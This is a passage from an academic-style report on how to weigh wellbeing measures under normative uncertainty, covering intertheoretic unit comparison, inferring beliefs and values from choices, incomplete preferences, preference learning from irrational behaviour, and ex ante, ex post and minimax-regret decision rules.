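The case of pleasure and beauty suggests another method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the common ground approach. The method is to find something the theories agree about and give it the same value on each. For moral weights, one's own experience is a natural candidate. Someone who knows directly how bad her own pain is could count it as 1 on both views about chickens, and treat other people's pain like hers. Sparing the hundred chickens would then be worth 5.05 on average, so she would help the chickens.

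A chicken that could reason would treat the value of its own pain as fixed and conclude that it should help the human. A defender could reply that the chicken and the human have different evidence, because each is directly acquainted only with its own pain, just as the scientists in the elephant example had measured only human brains. But this reply treats the uncertainty as factual. A person knows how her pain feels, but if she is unsure whether that feeling is what makes it matter, she does not know that her pain has the same value on both views.

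The choice of reference point can also determine whether A or B is better. In the worked example, if we treat the step from failure to B's result as equal on H and D, k is 1 and A is better. If we instead treat the step from failure to success as equal, k is 2.5 and B is better.

The essay on Reducing Suffering gives a more realistic case. Jim has a mostly painless life until he develops cancer at 23, suffers for several months and dies. A traditional utilitarian thinks his happiness outweighed his suffering ten to one, while a weak negative utilitarian, who gives extra weight to suffering, thinks his suffering outweighed his happiness ten to one. Suppose you give each view equal credence. If Jim's happiness counts as +10 on both views, his suffering counts as −1 on the first and −100 on the second, and his life scores −40.5 on average. If his suffering instead counts as −1 on both views,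 his happiness counts as +10 on the first and +0.1 on the second, and his life scores +4.05 on average.

One way to settle this might be to ask why the negative utilitarian disagrees. If she thinks other people underestimate agony, she may agree with them about happiness, which makes happiness the better reference, but if she thinks they overvalue ordinary pleasures, suffering is the better one. This approach is promising when theories overlap, but a measure that counts only how life feels and one that counts only whether people get what they want may share nothing that could serve as a reference. Both may count a pleasure that someone wants, but for different reasons and perhaps by different amounts.

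Some philosophers instead suppose that every theory assigns values on a single absolute scale. On one version, the values correspond to how strongly people should feel about what happens. Two theories could then rank everything identically by pleasure, even if people should feel deep distress at a hangnail according to one and only mild regret at mass torture according to the other. Riedener doubts that these are different views about value. Someone whose feelings were all proportionally stronger than another person's would be more emotional, but he does not think she would be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it is hard to see what evidence could favor one theory over the other.

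### Deriving the unit from a ranking of prospects

Riedener's own proposal works in the opposite direction. Instead of using a common unit to rank uncertain prospects, he derives the unit from a ranking of prospects that already takes uncertainty about the correct theory into account. He is concerned with theories about which outcomes are morally better, but the argument also fits wellbeing measures when W is a plain sum. A prospect gives a probability to each pair of a theory and an outcome, such as "H is correct and A succeeds". Riedener imposes three conditions:

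- Each theory's ranking of prospects satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for expected utility. The ranking is complete and transitive, a sufficiently small change in probabilities never reverses a strict ranking, and mixing two prospects with the same third prospect does not change which is better.
- The overall ranking, which takes uncertainty about the theories into account, satisfies the same axioms.
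- Suppose two prospects give each theory the same probability. If they are equally good on every theory that might be correct, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good on all of these theories and better on some, it is better overall.

He proves that there is then a function u(m,x), which gives a number to each pair of a theory m and an outcome x, such that the overall ranking follows the expected value of u. For each theory m, the numbers u(m,x) also represent that theory's own ranking. One can multiply all the numbers by the same positive constant, or add the same constant to all of them, but can no longer rescale D by itself.

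This is because we can treat each pair of a theory and an outcome as a single outcome. The second condition then guarantees a utility function u for the overall ranking, by the usual expected utility theorem. When prospects differ only in what happens if D is correct, their overall ranking depends only on the values of u for D, and by the third condition it must match D's own ranking. Those values are therefore D's original values up to a choice of unit and zero, and the overall ranking determines both.

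A single judgement is enough to determine k in the worked example. Suppose someone with equal credence in H and D considers A and B equally good overall when A's probability of success is q. Setting the two scores equal gives

k = (5q − 1.5) / (1.5 − 2q)

| Probability of success at which A and B are equally good | Value of k |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 5 |

By the third condition, q has to be between 0.3 and 0.75, because outside that range no measure ranks A and B differently. Once this judgement has determined k, it applies to every other choice that depends on H and D. (Someone who sees only a person's choices, and does not know her credences, faces a further problem, because the choices reveal only products of probability and utility.)

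Riedener then defines a difference in value on one theory as twice as large as a difference on another if it counts twice as much in the overall ranking. Given this definition, his theorem implies that the overall ranking follows expected value across theories.

Andrew Sepielli objects that this simply assumes that people should maximise expected value. Riedener replies that the three conditions already rule out most alternatives. For example, someone who always follows the theory she finds most probable violates the third condition, because she ignores the other theories even when that theory ranks the options equally. The definition only rules out giving some theory a constant extra weight beyond its probability. By Fallenstein and Stiennon's result, such a weight would have the same effect on choices as a larger unit.

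The third condition might seem doubtful, since ex post prioritarians such as Adler reject a similar condition for people when a gamble would leave some much worse off than others. Riedener finds no parallel reason to reject the condition for theories. A prospect that scores 31 on one theory and 10 on another does not leave anyone worse off than anyone else.

Another objection is that Riedener's definition gets the explanation backwards. The objector holds that A is better than B overall because of how much success matters on H compared with D, but on the definition, how much it matters is just its role in the ranking. Riedener replies that he is identifying two facts, not explaining one by the other, and that the ranking can have grounds of its own. He adds that anyone who wants the comparison to explain the ranking needs another definition of the comparison, which would face the same objection.

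This defends the definition but does not help someone who has no idea how A and B compare overall. Riedener judges which rankings are reasonable by general norms for forming beliefs, such as preferring simpler beliefs and not changing one's mind more than the evidence requires. Suppose someone has always thought that only pleasure is good, then comes to suspect that beauty is good too. The simplest view is that pleasure is worth the same whether or not beauty is good, rather than, say, 113.27 times as much if beauty is good. This view also changes her earlier beliefs the least.

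A person's beliefs about her past errors also matter. If she thinks she was merely insensitive to beauty, she has no reason to revise her view of pleasure. For theories with less in common, the norms can conflict, and Riedener only roughly sketches how to balance them. The norms do not provide a formula for the exchange rate between H and D.

Some philosophers think there is no common unit to find. Riedener quotes James Hudson, who imagines someone unsure whether pleasure or self-realisation is good. She is certain that one of them is worthless, so Hudson concludes that she can have no common measure for the two. Riedener replies with a case in which you are 99 percent confident that only pleasure matters and 1 percent confident that only beauty does. You can give a million people long and happy lives but lose a small sketch by Paul Klee, or save the sketch and let them live in agony. It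 seems clearly better to help the people. But if the two theories were wholly incomparable, neither choice would be better, because each is better on one of the theories. Given Riedener's other conditions, the judgement that helping the people is better implies that some comparisons between theories hold.

Comparisons between measures may still be imprecise. Riedener considers completeness the least plausible of his axioms, and without it the theorem gives a set of functions u instead of one. One prospect is then better than another only if it is better according to every function in the set, as with a set of admissible measures. In the worked example, if someone could say only that k is between 0.5 and 1.8, A would still be better than B. If she could only narrow k to between 0.5 and 2.5, neither action would be better than the other, and they would not be exactly equally good either.

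## Telling beliefs and values apart from choices

Riedener can recover the exchange rate k from a single judgement because he takes the person's credences as given. An observer who sees only what people choose has to work out their credences too. Suppose a patient declines treatment A, which might fail, and takes treatment B, which is certain to work. She values B at 3 and a failed treatment at 0. If she thinks A has a 70 percent chance of success and values success at 4, A has an expected value of 2.8. If she thinks it has a 28 percent chance and values success at 10, the expected value is also 2.8. She would make the same choices between A and any sure alternative in both cases, so an observer can't tell from them whether she expects A to fail or does not much want what it gives.

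### Bets and the assumption behind them

The observer could offer her a bet. If she would rather win €100 if A succeeds than win €100 if a fair coin lands heads, she seems to think that success is more likely than not. Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability shows how to infer beliefs from such preferences. But the inference works only if €100 is worth as much to her after a success as after a failure, and she may have more use for the money if her hearing has returned.

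The difficulty is general. Let p(s) be the probability of a state of the world s, and let u(s, x) be the value of getting x in that state. An action that gives x_s in each state scores

Σₛ p(s) · u(s, x_s)

Now multiply each state's probability by any positive number a(s), and divide every value in that state by the same number. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so divide them all by their sum, c:

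p′(s) = a(s) · p(s) / c and u′(s, x) = u(s, x) / a(s)

The product p′(s) · u′(s, x) equals p(s) · u(s, x) / c. Every action's score is therefore divided by c, so every choice stays the same. This is the loudness result again, with states of the world in place of moralities.

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published in 1987) illustrates the problem with a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. A decision theorist tries to infer from the husband's bets how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes four ways the wife's death might change what money is worth to him. In all four, $x is worth x to him if she lives.

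| Value of $x to him if she dies | Probability he gives to success | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 1/2 | The event he seems to think more likely depends on the stakes |
| −x | 2/3 | He thinks her death less likely than an impossible event |
| The same for every x | 1/2 | He is certain that she will live |
| x/2 | 1/2 | He thinks the probability that she will live is 2/3 |

In the first row, he becomes more cautious with money if she dies. He can choose between two bets. The first pays if she dies, which has a probability of 0.5. The second pays if she survives and he also wins a one-in-five draw, which has a combined probability of 0.1. With $100 at stake he prefers the second bet, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. With $9 at stake he prefers the first, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

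Savage's postulates exclude the first two rows. One postulate requires that the size of a prize not affect which event a person prefers to bet on. Another requires that someone who prefers one result to another overall also prefer it given any event that matters to his choices. A decision theorist could therefore tell from the husband's bets that something was wrong. Baccelli points out that rationality does not require the postulate about prize size, since it is not irrational to become more cautious after losing one's wife. He also considers the other postulate restrictive.

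The bets in the last two rows satisfy all of Savage's postulates. To infer beliefs from these bets, Savage also has to assume that a given result has the same value in every state. In the fourth row, the husband's bets fit two readings equally well. He could give his wife a 1/2 chance of surviving and value money half as much if she dies, or give her a 2/3 chance and value money the same either way. Savage's assumption selects the second reading, which is false.

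Savage's reply was to describe the results more fully, so that winning $50 with his wife alive and winning $50 with her dead are different results for the husband, with different values. The scoring formula already works with full descriptions of this kind. But Savage's method also requires the husband to rank acts that give the same result in every state, including one that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation has failed. Baccelli objects to these impossible acts, and also objects that the redescription leaves no way to express a value that depends on the state. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) makes the related objection that assuming the same results are available in every state makes no sense when someone may die or suffer a serious injury.

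### Asking about stipulated probabilities

In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler developed a way to identify beliefs without assuming that values are the same in every state. Baccelli presents their approach in three steps.

The first uses ordinary bets. For the husband in the fourth row, a dollar received if his wife lives counts twice as much as a dollar received if she dies. This 2-to-1 ratio combines probability and value.

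Next, the husband compares imaginary gambles in which the decision theorist sets the probabilities. He might suppose that his wife has an even chance of surviving, and say whether he would rather have $50 if she lives or $80 if she dies. His own forecast doesn't affect his answer. His answers to many such questions would show that a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she lives, which is again a ratio of 2 to 1.

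Finally, the decision theorist divides the first ratio by the second. The result is 1 to 1, so the husband thinks success and failure are equally likely. This step assumes that he ranks amounts of money within each state the same way in both sets of answers.

The method works less well for the husband in the third row. It can show that he would not care about money after his wife's death even if we stipulated that her death was likely, so his refusal to bet on it reflects his values. But it cannot recover the probability he assigns to her death, because any probability multiplied by a value difference of zero is zero.

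The inferred probabilities also depend on the method. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, Karni and Schmeidler's method guarantees a unique answer, while an alternative from 1983 doesn't and depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability. The paper adds that Karni and Schmeidler's probabilities can differ from those of Anscombe and Aumann's classic theorem even when a person's preferences look the same in every state. In the fourth row, for example, one method gives 1/2 and the other gives 2/3.

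The husband can say how he would compare operations with a 90 percent and a 40 percent chance of success, but he cannot choose what to believe about the operation his wife will have. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. Dreze and Rustichini, in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, also suggest using hypothetical preferences when the person cannot influence the event. An economist who accepts only observed choices as evidence therefore cannot determine the husband's beliefs.

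### When people hesitate

Someone who cannot decide between A and B might be unsure how likely A is to succeed or unsure how much success is worth. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call these indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. In their framework, an action leads to a lottery with known probabilities in each state, but the states themselves may have no known probabilities. They drop the axiom of completeness, which requires a person to be able to compare any two actions.

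Each kind of indecisiveness has its own model. If it concerns only beliefs, the person has one utility function u and a set M of probability distributions. She finds action f at least as good as action g if and only if

Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ Σₛ p(s) · u(g(s)) for every p in M

Here u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f gives in state s. If she is indecisive only about tastes, she has one distribution p and a set of utility functions, and the inequality must hold for every u in that set. In both models, she cannot compare two actions when members of the set rank them differently.

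Ok and colleagues keep the standard axioms of independence, which concerns mixtures, and continuity, which concerns small changes in probability. They prove that preferences satisfy these axioms and a partial form of completeness exactly when they fit one of the two models. A person who meets these conditions may be undecided about probabilities or about utilities, but not both.

The two models lead to different choices when the observer asks a different question. Suppose Ines thinks A's chance of success is between 0.3 and 0.7, and is sure that success is worth 7. Jonas is sure the chance is 0.5, but can't decide whether success is worth 10 or 4. Karim shares Ines's doubt about the chance and Jonas's doubt about the value.

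| Person | A or B? | A or B, if A's chance is known to be 0.5? | €100 if A succeeds, or €100 with a known chance of 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Hesitates | A | Hesitates |
| Jonas | Hesitates | Hesitates | €100 if A succeeds |
| Karim | Hesitates | Hesitates | Hesitates |

Stating the probability removes Ines's doubt, because A then scores 3.5. It doesn't help Jonas, for whom A scores either 5 or 2. The bet in the last column has the same prize on both sides, so Jonas can decide by comparing 0.5 with 0.4. Ines can't decide, because her range includes chances above and below 0.4. This test again assumes that €100 is worth the same whether or not A succeeds.

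Karim fits neither pure model. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, give axioms for people like him, whose preferences require many distributions and many utility functions. In a related working paper, *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences*, they obtain the two pure models as special cases. Riella (2015), in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty*, characterises the model with many distributions and many utilities, and the one with a single distribution. Riella starts from which actions a person finds at least as good as others, rather than which she finds strictly better, as Galaabaatar and Karni do. Riella's kind of data can be used to distinguish a person who finds two actions equally good from one who cannot compare them.

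Separate lists of admissible probabilities and admissible utilities may leave out important information because, as with credences in the joint formula, we also need to know which probabilities go with which utilities. Suppose Lena thinks that either H is correct and A's chance is 0.3, or D is correct and A's chance is 0.7. A scores 3 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so she chooses B. If she instead considered every combination of the two measures and the two chances, A's score would range from 1.2 to 7, and she would be undecided.

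*A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) represents preferences by a set of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function. Even with two axioms about state-independence, the utilities are only "almost state-independent", a term the paper defines. State-dependence is hard to exclude because averaging two pairs can produce it. Suppose one pair gives two states probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 with utility function u₁, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3 with u₂. The average of their scores values a result y at 0.15u₁(y) + 0.35u₂(y) in the first state and 0.35u₁(y) + 0.15u₂(y) in the second, so its values depend on the state. Adding this average to the set would not change any choice, because an action that is better on both pairs is also better on their average.

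Some evidence suggests that hesitation often concerns values. In one laboratory experiment, about 40 percent of subjects expressed incomplete preferences, though they did so infrequently. The rates were similar whether their beliefs were precise or imprecise, and when the experimenters supplied the probabilities. By the test in the table, these subjects resemble Jonas more than Ines. Their choices were less consistent when they were forced to choose, so an observer who records only forced choices may mistake indecision for a preference.

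The "Don't know" answers in Burone and Decancq's survey support the same conclusion, because respondents gave them when comparing lives without any stated risk. But the answers are weaker evidence about values if they partly reflect uncertainty about facts. For example, someone who has been ill for years may not know what perfect health would be like for her, which is partly a factual question. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) defines separate measures of how incomplete a person's beliefs and tastes are, which would let researchers compare the two directly.

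### When behavior contains mistakes

In the examples so far, everyone has acted sensibly on their beliefs and values, but the patient who declined A might instead have misunderstood a leaflet or put off the decision until it was too late. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an AI system could learn what people want from behavior that contains such mistakes. The usual approach, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behavior, typically assuming that they act optimally or make only random errors.

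They describe a person by a policy, π, which specifies what she does in every situation. Her reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation. A "planner", p, represents her reasoning, biases and limited foresight, and turns her reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behavior if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that every reward function R is compatible with every policy π, because one can choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the machine has complete information about what the person would do in every situation. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that without further assumptions, the machine could do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

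A natural reply is that an explanation on which behavior has nothing to do with rewards is contrived, and that a machine should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. They compare sensible explanations with three degenerate ones:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
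- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. A short program can produce π from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each degenerate pair adds only a few short instructions to π, so it is close to this minimum.

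A sensible explanation also has a rival with the opposite values. If p(R) = π, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of its reward function and then acts as p would. Given −R, it therefore also produces π. The second explanation adds only two minus signs, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish someone who wants to recover and usually acts sensibly from someone who wants to stay ill and reliably acts against her own aims.

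A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The results therefore hold only for languages in which short programs can express operations such as reversing a sign, as they can in ordinary languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. For example, its planner would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. These arguments are qualitative, and the conjecture could be false. The main problem would remain even then, because a machine would still have no reason to prefer the sensible explanation to its reversal.

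This problem goes deeper than the one in Aumann's example. Multiplying a probability by a positive number changes how much a result seems to matter to someone, but not whether she wants it. If there is no limit to the mistakes she might make, we can't be sure even whether she wants it.

### Assumptions that could separate them

People manage to judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that a machine would need some of them too, because it cannot learn them from observation alone.

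One common assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always. If V(A) and V(B) are the scores of the two actions for a person, then

P(A) = e^(βV(A)) / (e^(βV(A)) + e^(βV(B)))

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β at 1, someone for whom A scores 3.5 and B scores 3 chooses A about 62 percent of the time. This formula allows for random mistakes but not for systematic ones. Suppose patients with the same beliefs and values decline A nine times in ten, and the observer assumes that they know its success rate to be 0.5. She will calculate that A scores about 0.8 for them and that success is worth about 1.6. They would behave in the same way if success were worth 10 to them and they thought it had an 8 percent chance.

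Researchers have also modelled particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, and estimated them together with preferences. This works when the observer has the right list of biases, but people can disagree about what belongs on it. If Ines follows the worst-case rule, A scores 2.1 for her and she takes B. An observer who assumes that she maximises expected value and gives success a probability of 0.5 will conclude that success is worth less than 6 to her, when it is worth 7. An observer who models her caution could avoid this error, but would still have to decide whether the caution is a bias to correct for or a reasonable response to poor evidence that should be respected.

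Stated beliefs can narrow the possibilities. If the patient says A has a 70 percent chance and still takes B, success must be worth less than about 4.3 to her, provided she means what she says and acts on it. If she says 30 percent, the same choice shows only that success is worth less than 10. Paying people for accurate forecasts does not fully remove the need to trust them. Suppose the husband in the fourth row pays a penalty equal to his Brier score. He believes success has a probability of 1/2, but he minds losing money less if his wife dies, so he does best by reporting 2/3, the same figure his bets suggested.

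Researchers can instead supply the probabilities, as Cooper and colleagues did in their experiment with described lives. If a patient accepts that A has a 0.5 chance of success, maximises expected value, and still declines A, she must value success at less than 6. Supplying the probabilities removes doubt about the forecast but not about how people use it, because people may still give small probabilities too much weight.

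An observer who got all of this right would know what the patient wants, but that may differ from what is good for her. She may decline A because her daughter would have to give up a job to look after her during the recovery. Her refusal would then be well informed and free of mistakes, and success might still be worth 10 to her own wellbeing.

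## Caution toward each kind of uncertainty

If nobody can find out whether success is worth 10 or 4 to the patient, her doctor may want to be more cautious than a plain average allows. Suppose one action is certain to produce an outcome worth 5 on H and 2 on D, while another tosses a fair coin between an outcome worth 5 on both measures and one worth 2 on both. If H and D are equally likely to be right, each action averages 3.5, so someone who maximises the average should be indifferent between them, even though the first involves uncertainty about the measure and the second uncertainty about the outcome. Rules that give extra weight to bad results can rank one action above the other.

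### Weighting first or averaging first

Prioritarians already use such a rule, because the square root makes low wellbeing count for more. They have to decide whether to apply it before or after averaging over the measures, and the order can matter even when only one person is affected and the outcome of each option is certain. Suppose option X's outcome is worth 10 on H and 0 on D, and option Y's is worth 4 on both. With equal credence in H and D, the scores are as follows.

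| Order of calculation | Score of X | Score of Y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root on each measure, then average | 0.5 × √10 + 0.5 × √0 = 1.58 | 2 | Y |
| Average the measures, then square root | √5 = 2.24 | 2 | X |

The case for averaging first is that only one person's life is at stake, and the analyst's best estimate is that X is worth 5 to that person and Y is worth 4. Giving priority to the worse off is a way to settle conflicts between people, and there is no such conflict here. An analyst who chooses Y is choosing the option they expect to be worse for the person.

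The case for weighting first is easier to see with two people. Suppose one policy would give Jo a wellbeing of 25 on H and 81 on D, and Kim 81 on H and 25 on D. A second policy would give each of them 50 on both measures. This is Adler's gamble from the start of the report, with uncertainty about the measure in place of the coin. An analyst who averages first prefers the unequal policy, although she knows she would reject it whichever measure turned out to be correct. Adler's argument for the ex post approach therefore applies unchanged.

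How much the order matters also depends on where we set zero. If we add 2.25 to every number, X and Y tie when we weight first, with a score of 2.5 each. If we add more than that, X is better in either order. An analyst who weights first therefore has to justify her choice of zero as well as her credences.

### The parallel dispute about outcomes

Economists have argued for decades about a similar choice, in which the outcomes are uncertain rather than the measures. Mongin and Pivato's survey, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describes it as a dispute about whether society should respect the unanimous preferences people have before the uncertainty is resolved (ex ante) or afterwards (ex post). Averaging the measures first corresponds to the ex ante approach, and weighting first corresponds to the ex post approach.

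One argument for the ex ante approach is about fairness. If two patients need the same kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, although one patient will go without either way. Peter Diamond made this kind of objection to Harsanyi in 1967. The argument is less convincing when the uncertainty is about which measure is correct. The coin gives each patient a real chance of the kidney, but doubt about H and D gives Jo and Kim no such chance, because if H is correct, Jo was always going to be the one at 25.

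The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that people should decide as they would with full information, whenever they can tell what that decision would be. If full information includes knowing the correct measure, this principle favors the equal policy for Jo and Kim. It doesn't settle the choice between X and Y, because someone with full information would choose X if H is correct and Y if D is correct.

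In 2010 Fleurbaey proposed a criterion that fits both of these judgements. For each possible outcome, one finds the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. He proposed it for uncertain outcomes, but the same arithmetic works for uncertainty about measures. X is equivalent to 10 on H and 0 on D, an average of 5, so it is better than Y. The unequal policy is equivalent to Jo and Kim each having ((5 + 9)/2)² = 49 on either measure, so 50 each is better.

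The drawback is that people whom the decision does not affect can change the ranking. Suppose the person choosing between X and Y has a neighbour whose wellbeing is 9 on both measures under either option. The average equivalent level is now about 5.87 for X and 6.25 for Y, so Y ranks higher. Any neighbour with wellbeing above about 1.4 would have the same effect. Adding up square roots avoids this, because the neighbour adds 3 to the total for both options.

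### When people disagree about the probabilities

So far everyone has shared the same probabilities. When their probabilities differ, the ex ante and ex post criteria generally conflict even for a utilitarian, as Mongin and Pivato explain in their survey. Suppose a town is considering a canal. Rosa would gain 3 units of wellbeing if the coming years are wet and lose 5 if they are dry, and she gives wet years a probability of 0.9. Sam would lose 5 if they are wet and gain 3 if they are dry, and he gives wet years a probability of 0.1. Each expects to gain 2.2, so the ex ante criterion approves the canal. But their combined wellbeing would fall by 2 whatever the weather. If they had agreed on the probability, at least one of them would have expected to lose.

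Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, call this kind of agreement spurious and look for compromises between the two criteria. In their model, each state of the world has an objective part, to which everyone assigns the same probabilities, and a subjective part, about which people can disagree. They start from preferences alone and derive both the probabilities and whether people share them from conditions on those preferences.

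Mongin and Pivato prove two theorems, each of which keeps one criterion in full and as much of the other as possible. The theorem that keeps the ex ante criterion uses each person's own probabilities for the subjective part of the uncertainty, and society forms none of its own. If uncertainty about the weather is subjective, society still approves the canal. The theorem that keeps the ex post criterion requires society to respect unanimity only about prospects in which the subjective part is settled. Society then forms its own probabilities for the weather, and if it gives Rosa and Sam equal weight, it rejects the canal whatever those probabilities are. These probabilities are unconnected to individual ones, whereas an earlier compromise by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) made society's probabilities a weighted average of them.

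Both of their sources of uncertainty concern outcomes. Once the state is known, everyone's payoff is also known, and there is no doubt about how to turn the outcome into a number. "Subjective" here means only that people assign different probabilities.

One could nevertheless reinterpret the subjective part as the question of which measure is correct. On the ex ante compromise, an analyst would then score each person's life using that person's own credences in the measures. For a patient who is sure of D, success would be worth 4. On the ex post compromise, society would use its own credences, and if these were evenly divided, success would be worth 7. The first treatment respects the patient's view of her own life, which is also why Adler and Decancq favor preferences. But the model allows any combination of payoffs, and real outcomes may not supply every combination of scores on H and D.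 (Mongin and Pivato adopt this assumption for mathematical simplicity and think that more realistic ones could replace it.)

Work that does combine uncertainty about value with uncertainty about outcomes has found a related ambiguity in the plain average. *Decision under normative uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) shows that "maximise expected value" has an ex ante version, an ex post version and several hybrids, which can lead to different choices. An earlier version of the paper, *Expected value under normative uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2019), traces the difference to how much uncertainty remains in the prospect evaluated under each theory of value.

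Suppose that D incorporates risk aversion, so that an even chance of 4 or 0 is only as good as 1 for certain. On H, a gamble is worth its expected value, and A's chance of success is known to be 0.5. If the analyst values the whole gamble on each measure and then averages, A scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, the same as B. If she instead values each result separately and weights it by its probability, A scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5. The two calculations agree if gambles are also worth their expected value on D, as the report's formulas have assumed until now.

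### Worst case, regret and unanimity

An analyst who doesn't trust her credences might want a rule that doesn't use them. Manski (2024), in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, describes two such rules that apply to a list of possible states. He notes that the states can include different welfare functions, such as when a utilitarian planner doesn't know what people prefer. Under the test from the start of the report, not knowing people's preferences counts as missing a fact, but the arithmetic is the same if the states include different theories of wellbeing.

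The worst-case rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler applied to probabilities, chooses the action with the highest minimum score. Minimax regret instead compares each action with the best that was available. If V(a, s) is the score of action a in state s, then

regret(a, s) = max over d of V(d, s) − V(a, s)

where d ranges over the available actions. The rule chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. In the worked example, each combination of a measure and a success probability is a state.

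| Correct measure | Probability that A succeeds | Score of A | Score of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| D | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Worst case** | | **1.2** | **3** | **1.8** | **4** |

The worst-case rule picks B. Minimax regret picks A, as the plain average does, but for a different reason. Choosing B could mean missing out on 4 points, while choosing A could mean missing out on at most 1.8. Unanimity across the measures ranks neither first, because with the success probability averaged to 0.5, A is better on H and B is better on D.

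Both rules need a common unit even without credences, because they compare a number from H with a number from D. They therefore depend on k, the factor by which we multiply D's values. A's largest regret is 1.8k and B's is 4, so minimax regret chooses B instead of A when k is above about 2.22. Giving the two measures equal ranges would set k at 2.5 and reverse the choice.

The worst-case rule also needs a common zero. If we add 5 to every value on D, the ranking of actions on D stays the same. But A's lowest score rises from 1.2 to 3, and the two actions tie. Regret does not change, because the 5 cancels when we subtract one score from another. Unanimity needs neither a common unit nor a common zero.

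Both cautious rules also ignore how likely each measure is to be correct. Suppose the analyst has 1 percent credence in a third measure, on which success is worth −20, failure is worth 0 and B is worth 3. A's average score falls only from 3.5 to about 3.37, so A is still better than B on average. But A's worst score falls to −14 and its largest regret rises to 17, so both rules now pick B. An analyst using either rule must therefore decide which measures to include, and that decision may be as hard to defend as a set of credences.

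In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out a further problem with minimax regret. Adding an option can change which of the other options is best under the rule, even if nobody would choose the new one. Suppose the patient could also choose action C, which is certain to score 0 on H and 6 on D. The patient could now miss out on 4.8 points by choosing A if D is correct. The largest regrets are 4.8 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C, so the rule picks B. Someone who wanted the patient to choose B could therefore get that result by mentioning C.

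Manski replies that consistency across different lists of options isn't valuable in itself. In his view, what matters is how well people fare in the decision at hand, and if minimax regret picks out a single action, no alternative is at least as good in every state and better in some. This is true of B once C is available, but it was also true of A before C was added, so it doesn't explain why adding C should change the choice.

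### A study of climate models and discount rates

*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applies minimax regret to how quickly the world should cut carbon emissions when planners don't know which climate model is correct, a factual question, or which discount rate to use, a normative one. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a planner reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. A cost a century from now counts for about 37 percent of the same cost today at a discount rate of 1 percent, and about 0.09 percent at a rate of 7 percent.

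They combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, to get 42 possible states. For the same cumulative emissions, the most sensitive model predicts about 55 percent more warming than the least sensitive. For each state, they calculated the path of emission cuts that would minimise the total discounted cost of the cuts and of climate damage. They calculated the regret of each of these 42 policies, and of making no cuts, in every state. They assumed that planners commit to a path at the start and do not revise it as they learn.

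For example, in the model from Britain's Hadley Centre with a 1 percent discount rate, making no cuts would cost 42.02 percent of the present value of future world output, while the best policy would cost 3.51 percent. The study's regret for this case is the difference, 38.51, so the regrets seem to be in percentage points of discounted output. With a 5 percent discount rate, the two costs are only 0.79 and 0.51 percent.

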